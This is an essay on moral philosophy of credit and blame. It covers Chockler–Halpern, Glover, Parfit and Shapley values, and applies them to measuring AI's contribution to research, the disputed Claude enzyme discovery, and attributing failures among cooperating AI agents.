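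Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. They define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that person should have expected, given what they knew. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one rifle has live bullets and none of the men knows which, the man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that for legal purposes what a person should have known may matter more than what he did know, and that their definitions leave out intentions, which are also needed for moral judgements.

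### "If I don't, someone else will"

People often mention a backup to justify something they are about to do. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, discusses a scientist considering a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same.

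The argument is awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. As the philosopher Shelly Kagan explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), they can condemn an act only if it makes a difference, and here the act apparently makes none.

The scientist's statement is relevant but incomplete as advice about what to do. Even if the weapons get made either way, his choice will have other effects. Glover notes that the scientist could look for more useful research instead, whereas a rival who cares less about usefulness might not. His refusal might slightly discourage his colleagues from such work, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job intending to work as slowly as he could, he would have to deceive people every day, and might find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

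Glover also describes spirals, in which a small effect leads to more of the same. A vote for a small party won't elect anyone this year, but a larger total makes the party look like a possible winner and attracts more voters next time. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, highlights his point that it can be unfair not to do your part even when doing it would change nothing. Glover admits that side effects won't always defeat the argument. A scientist with no influence, no other prospects and a large family to support might be right to take the job.

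The scientist may also be less certain that someone would replace him than he sounds. If there is a 90% chance that someone else will do the work, refusing prevents a tenth of the expected harm. Parfit (1984), in *Five Mistakes In Moral Mathematics*, makes the same calculation for voting. He assumes that one vote has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a US presidential election. With two hundred million Americans, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit per person of that candidate winning, which could easily exceed the trouble of voting.

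None of this changes what the scientist did. If he takes the job and designs a weapon, then he, not the rival who would have replaced him, designed it. The trainee assassin killed his victim even though his supervisor was ready to fire. "Someone else would have done it" is a claim about what would have changed if the person had not acted, so it can't be used to deny that they acted.

Writers in effective altruism use the difference view to measure achievement. The forum essay *Cooperative or competitive altruism* quotes William MacAskill as saying that the good you achieve is the difference between what results from your actions and what would have happened anyway. The essay also repeats an example from Benjamin Todd. In it, you push the paramedics aside at an accident and revive the victim yourself, but because you have less training, you permanently damage his spine. Someone deciding whether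 to step in should think about the paramedics. But afterwards it is still true that you revived the man, that you injured him, and that he would have been better off without you.

### Shares as a guide to choosing

Sempere wants people to choose whatever maximises their Shapley value, because he thinks but-for reasoning leads groups to make bad choices. Suppose Alice and Bob can either jointly fund a project worth 15 units, which achieves nothing if only half-funded, or each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units.

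| | Bob funds the joint project | Bob funds his own |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds the joint project | 15 | 10 |
| Alice funds her own | 10 | 20 |

Two funders do best by funding separate projects worth 10 each, for a total of 20, rather than a joint project that needs them both and is worth 15. But each can claim a but-for credit of 15 for the joint project and only 10 for a separate one, so funders competing for credit would choose the worse result. Shapley values avoid this problem because each funder gets 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one.

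The numbers have the same structure as a case that *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988) takes from Donald Regan. Parfit argues that each person should predict what the other will do and then choose the act with the best expected result. Alice can expect Bob to aim for 20, so she should too. Even if she thinks he is equally likely to do either, the expected result is 15 if she funds her own project and 12.5 if she funds the joint one. So Alice can choose well here by but-for reasoning if she uses it to compare results rather than to gain credit.

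In his 1984 book, Parfit argued that we sometimes need to judge acts as a set. In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse, and he thought that each torturer acts wrongly because of what they do together. In the 1988 draft he withdrew this appeal and said that we never need it. Others have continued to defend a similar view. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* argues that an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that harm people, even if taking part has no importance in itself.

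Parfit also thought that dividing results equally gives bad advice. Philosophy Now retells two of his rescue cases. If you join four people who would save a hundred lives without you, an equal share credits you with 20, but you have saved nobody and should go wherever you can save someone. In the other case, saving the hundred takes you and three others, and you could save fifty people elsewhere alone. Your equal share of the hundred is 25, so you would leave to save the fifty, and the hundred would die.

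A defender of Shapley values can reply that if the other three have already committed to helping, we should treat their help as part of the situation. Commenters on *Cooperative or competitive altruism* point out that when only one person still has a decision to make, the Shapley value equals the but-for figure. This gives the right answer in the rescue, but only because the Shapley value then assigns credit the same way the difference view does.

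When several people still have to decide, neither method is reliable. In the essay's example, three teams are developing a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. If the other two are sure to try, a team's effort adds only the 12.5% chance that it alone succeeds. The three teams' contributions add up to 37.5%, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. Shapley values divide that 87.5% into three equal shares of about 29%.

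One commenter considered a case where success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The expected profit is 4 − 2 = 2 with one team, 6 − 4 = 2 with two, and 7 − 6 = 1 with three, so the third team should stay out. But with three teams, each one's Shapley value is about 2.33, which is more than the 2 it spends, so a team that compared this with doing nothing would go ahead. If instead every team assumed that the other two would try, all three would stay out and nobody would get a vaccine. The commenter suggests that the teams agree on how many should try, which works if they share a goal and are few enough to negotiate.

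### How much of the work AI does

Figures about AI's contribution to AI research seem to conflict because some measure what a system produced and others measure the difference it made. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, stated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August. But in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks published the same month, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

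The 80% and the 26% are production figures. They describe who did the work, as a log of helm orders would. To find out how much faster research went because of AI, we have to compare it with the same research without AI. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with the following breakdown:

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| People writing code | 30 | 6 |
| People checking the AI's code | 0 | 6 |
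| Choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting them | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 82 |

The AI writes 80% of the code, but the project goes only 1.22 times as fast. Even if the AI wrote all of the code instantly and without mistakes, the project would still take 70 hours, which is 1.43 times as fast as before. To double the pace, the AI would have to take over much of the other work too.

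Engineers who lost Claude would also have a backup, because they would write the code themselves or use a rival's model. Some of the 80% may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, which raises Claude's share of the output without saving anyone time. But failing to find a doubling doesn't rule out a smaller effect. A lasting speed-up of 1.5 times would be very valuable and would fit all three of Anthropic's figures.

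Controlled trials measure the difference more directly. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Someone can see the code a model produces but not how long the task would have taken without it.

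That result concerns tools from early 2025, and the follow-up that METR described in February 2026 pointed towards a speed-up. But it was hard to compare work with and without AI, because some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and those may well be the tasks where AI helps most. As people come to rely on a tool, it gets harder to find participants willing to work without it.

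The result also depends on which outcome a trial measures. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The group with AI was not significantly faster and scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the group without it. The assistant may have written much of their code, but its contribution to their understanding of the library was negative.

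### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had identified an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase. Anthropic compared the pattern to CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. It said its scientists had given only high-level direction. Nobody has established what the system does.

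A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He and his colleagues had not published their later findings, but they had used Claude for three years and shown it a draft of his dissertation and a manuscript about the system. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system.

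Both sides could be mostly right. Mestre's group may have found the system first, and Claude may have found it again without their help, as Leibniz did with calculus. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at another institute, confirmed that many people in the field already knew of Mestre's work. That supports Mestre's claim to priority but doesn't show how Claude reached its result.

Mestre's evidence that his work influenced Claude is indirect. The systems are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequences, yet the agents found them quickly. Claude also supported its finding with raw data from a 2022 experiment that Mestre's group had analysed a year earlier and discussed with Claude. Two researchers who study the same viruses and look for the same RNA could easily arrive at the same dataset, so the overlap may be a coincidence, and Mestre himself accepts that coincidences happen.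 NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

The counterfactual question is whether the agents would have found the pattern if Mestre had never used Claude. Anthropic could search its training data for his material, or let an outsider do so. It could also repeat the agents' search with a model trained before he shared his findings. If the older model found the pattern, his uploads weren't necessary, but if it failed, it might just be less capable. A denial that covers only transcripts doesn't rule out other routes, such as the patent filing, though it is unclear whether the filing mentions the RNA pattern.

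How much credit Claude deserves also depends on how we describe the outcome. According to NDTV, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claimed credit only for finding the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had found the pattern too, more than a year before. If he is right, biologists would have learned of the system when his group published, and on the difference view Claude only made this happen sooner. On the production view, Claude's agents would still deserve credit for their search if they carried it out unaided. If Mestre's uploads guided them, he helped to produce their result, and Anthropic's claim that its AI took the first steps of a discovery "on its own" is false.

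Anthropic's scientists also contributed. They chose the family of enzymes and gave the agents five starting examples, but did not publish the exact prompts. A Shapley calculation would be easy to manipulate here, because the result depends on how the parties are counted. If the discovery needed both the scientists and Claude, and each counts as one party, each gets half the credit. If it needed the scientists and all 950 agents, and each agent counts separately while the scientists still count as one party, the scientists get 1/951.

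### Finding which agent caused a failure

When several AI agents fail at a shared task, their developers need to know which one to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test of this from records of failures in 127 systems of cooperating language models. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues define that error as the earliest step at which correcting the agent's action would have led to success.

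Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find these errors from the records. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best result for finding the exact step was only 14.2%. The records describe what happened, not what would have happened after a correction, so the models had to guess.

The definition is also a but-for test, so it can miss mistakes when each would have been enough to cause the failure. If one agent misreads the question and another later deletes the answer file, the task still fails if only one mistake is corrected, so neither counts as decisive. A developer would want to fix both. Under Halpern's definition, the two mistakes would be a joint cause.

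*AgenTracer* (2025), a successor, gets better evidence by rerunning tasks. It replaces an agent's action with a corrected one and checks whether the system then succeeds. It also inserts mistakes into successful runs, so that the cause of the resulting failure is known, and uses both kinds of example to train a small model to find errors. However, inserted errors may be easier to find than those that agents make on their own.

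*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025), a preprint, presents a method for dividing credit among several agents. It combines a causal model of the agents with Shapley values, and simulates how the others would respond if one agent had acted differently. It also scores how much more the group achieves than its members' separate contributions would suggest. Exact Shapley values require the result for every possible subset of agents, or 1,024 subsets for ten agents and about 10²⁸⁶ for 950, so Weinberg estimates the values from a random sample. He reports that this takes 0.79 seconds on average for each dataset and that the scores vary little. However, they would vary just as little if the causal model were wrong.

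### How people credit work done with AI

How people divide credit depends on more than who did what. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers about writing with a partner, and they consistently gave an AI partner less credit than a human partner for the same contribution. This might be because they thought of the AI as a tool, or because a program, unlike a person, can't benefit from credit.

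The credit they withhold from the AI doesn't all go to its user. In *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave a user more credit for a beneficial text if the language model that helped write it had learned from the user's earlier writing than if it was a standard model. For harmful texts, the type of model mostly made no significant difference to how much they blamed the user. A person's past work can therefore earn them credit for a text that a model wrote. This is close to what Mestre is asking for, although nobody has shown that Claude learned from his work.
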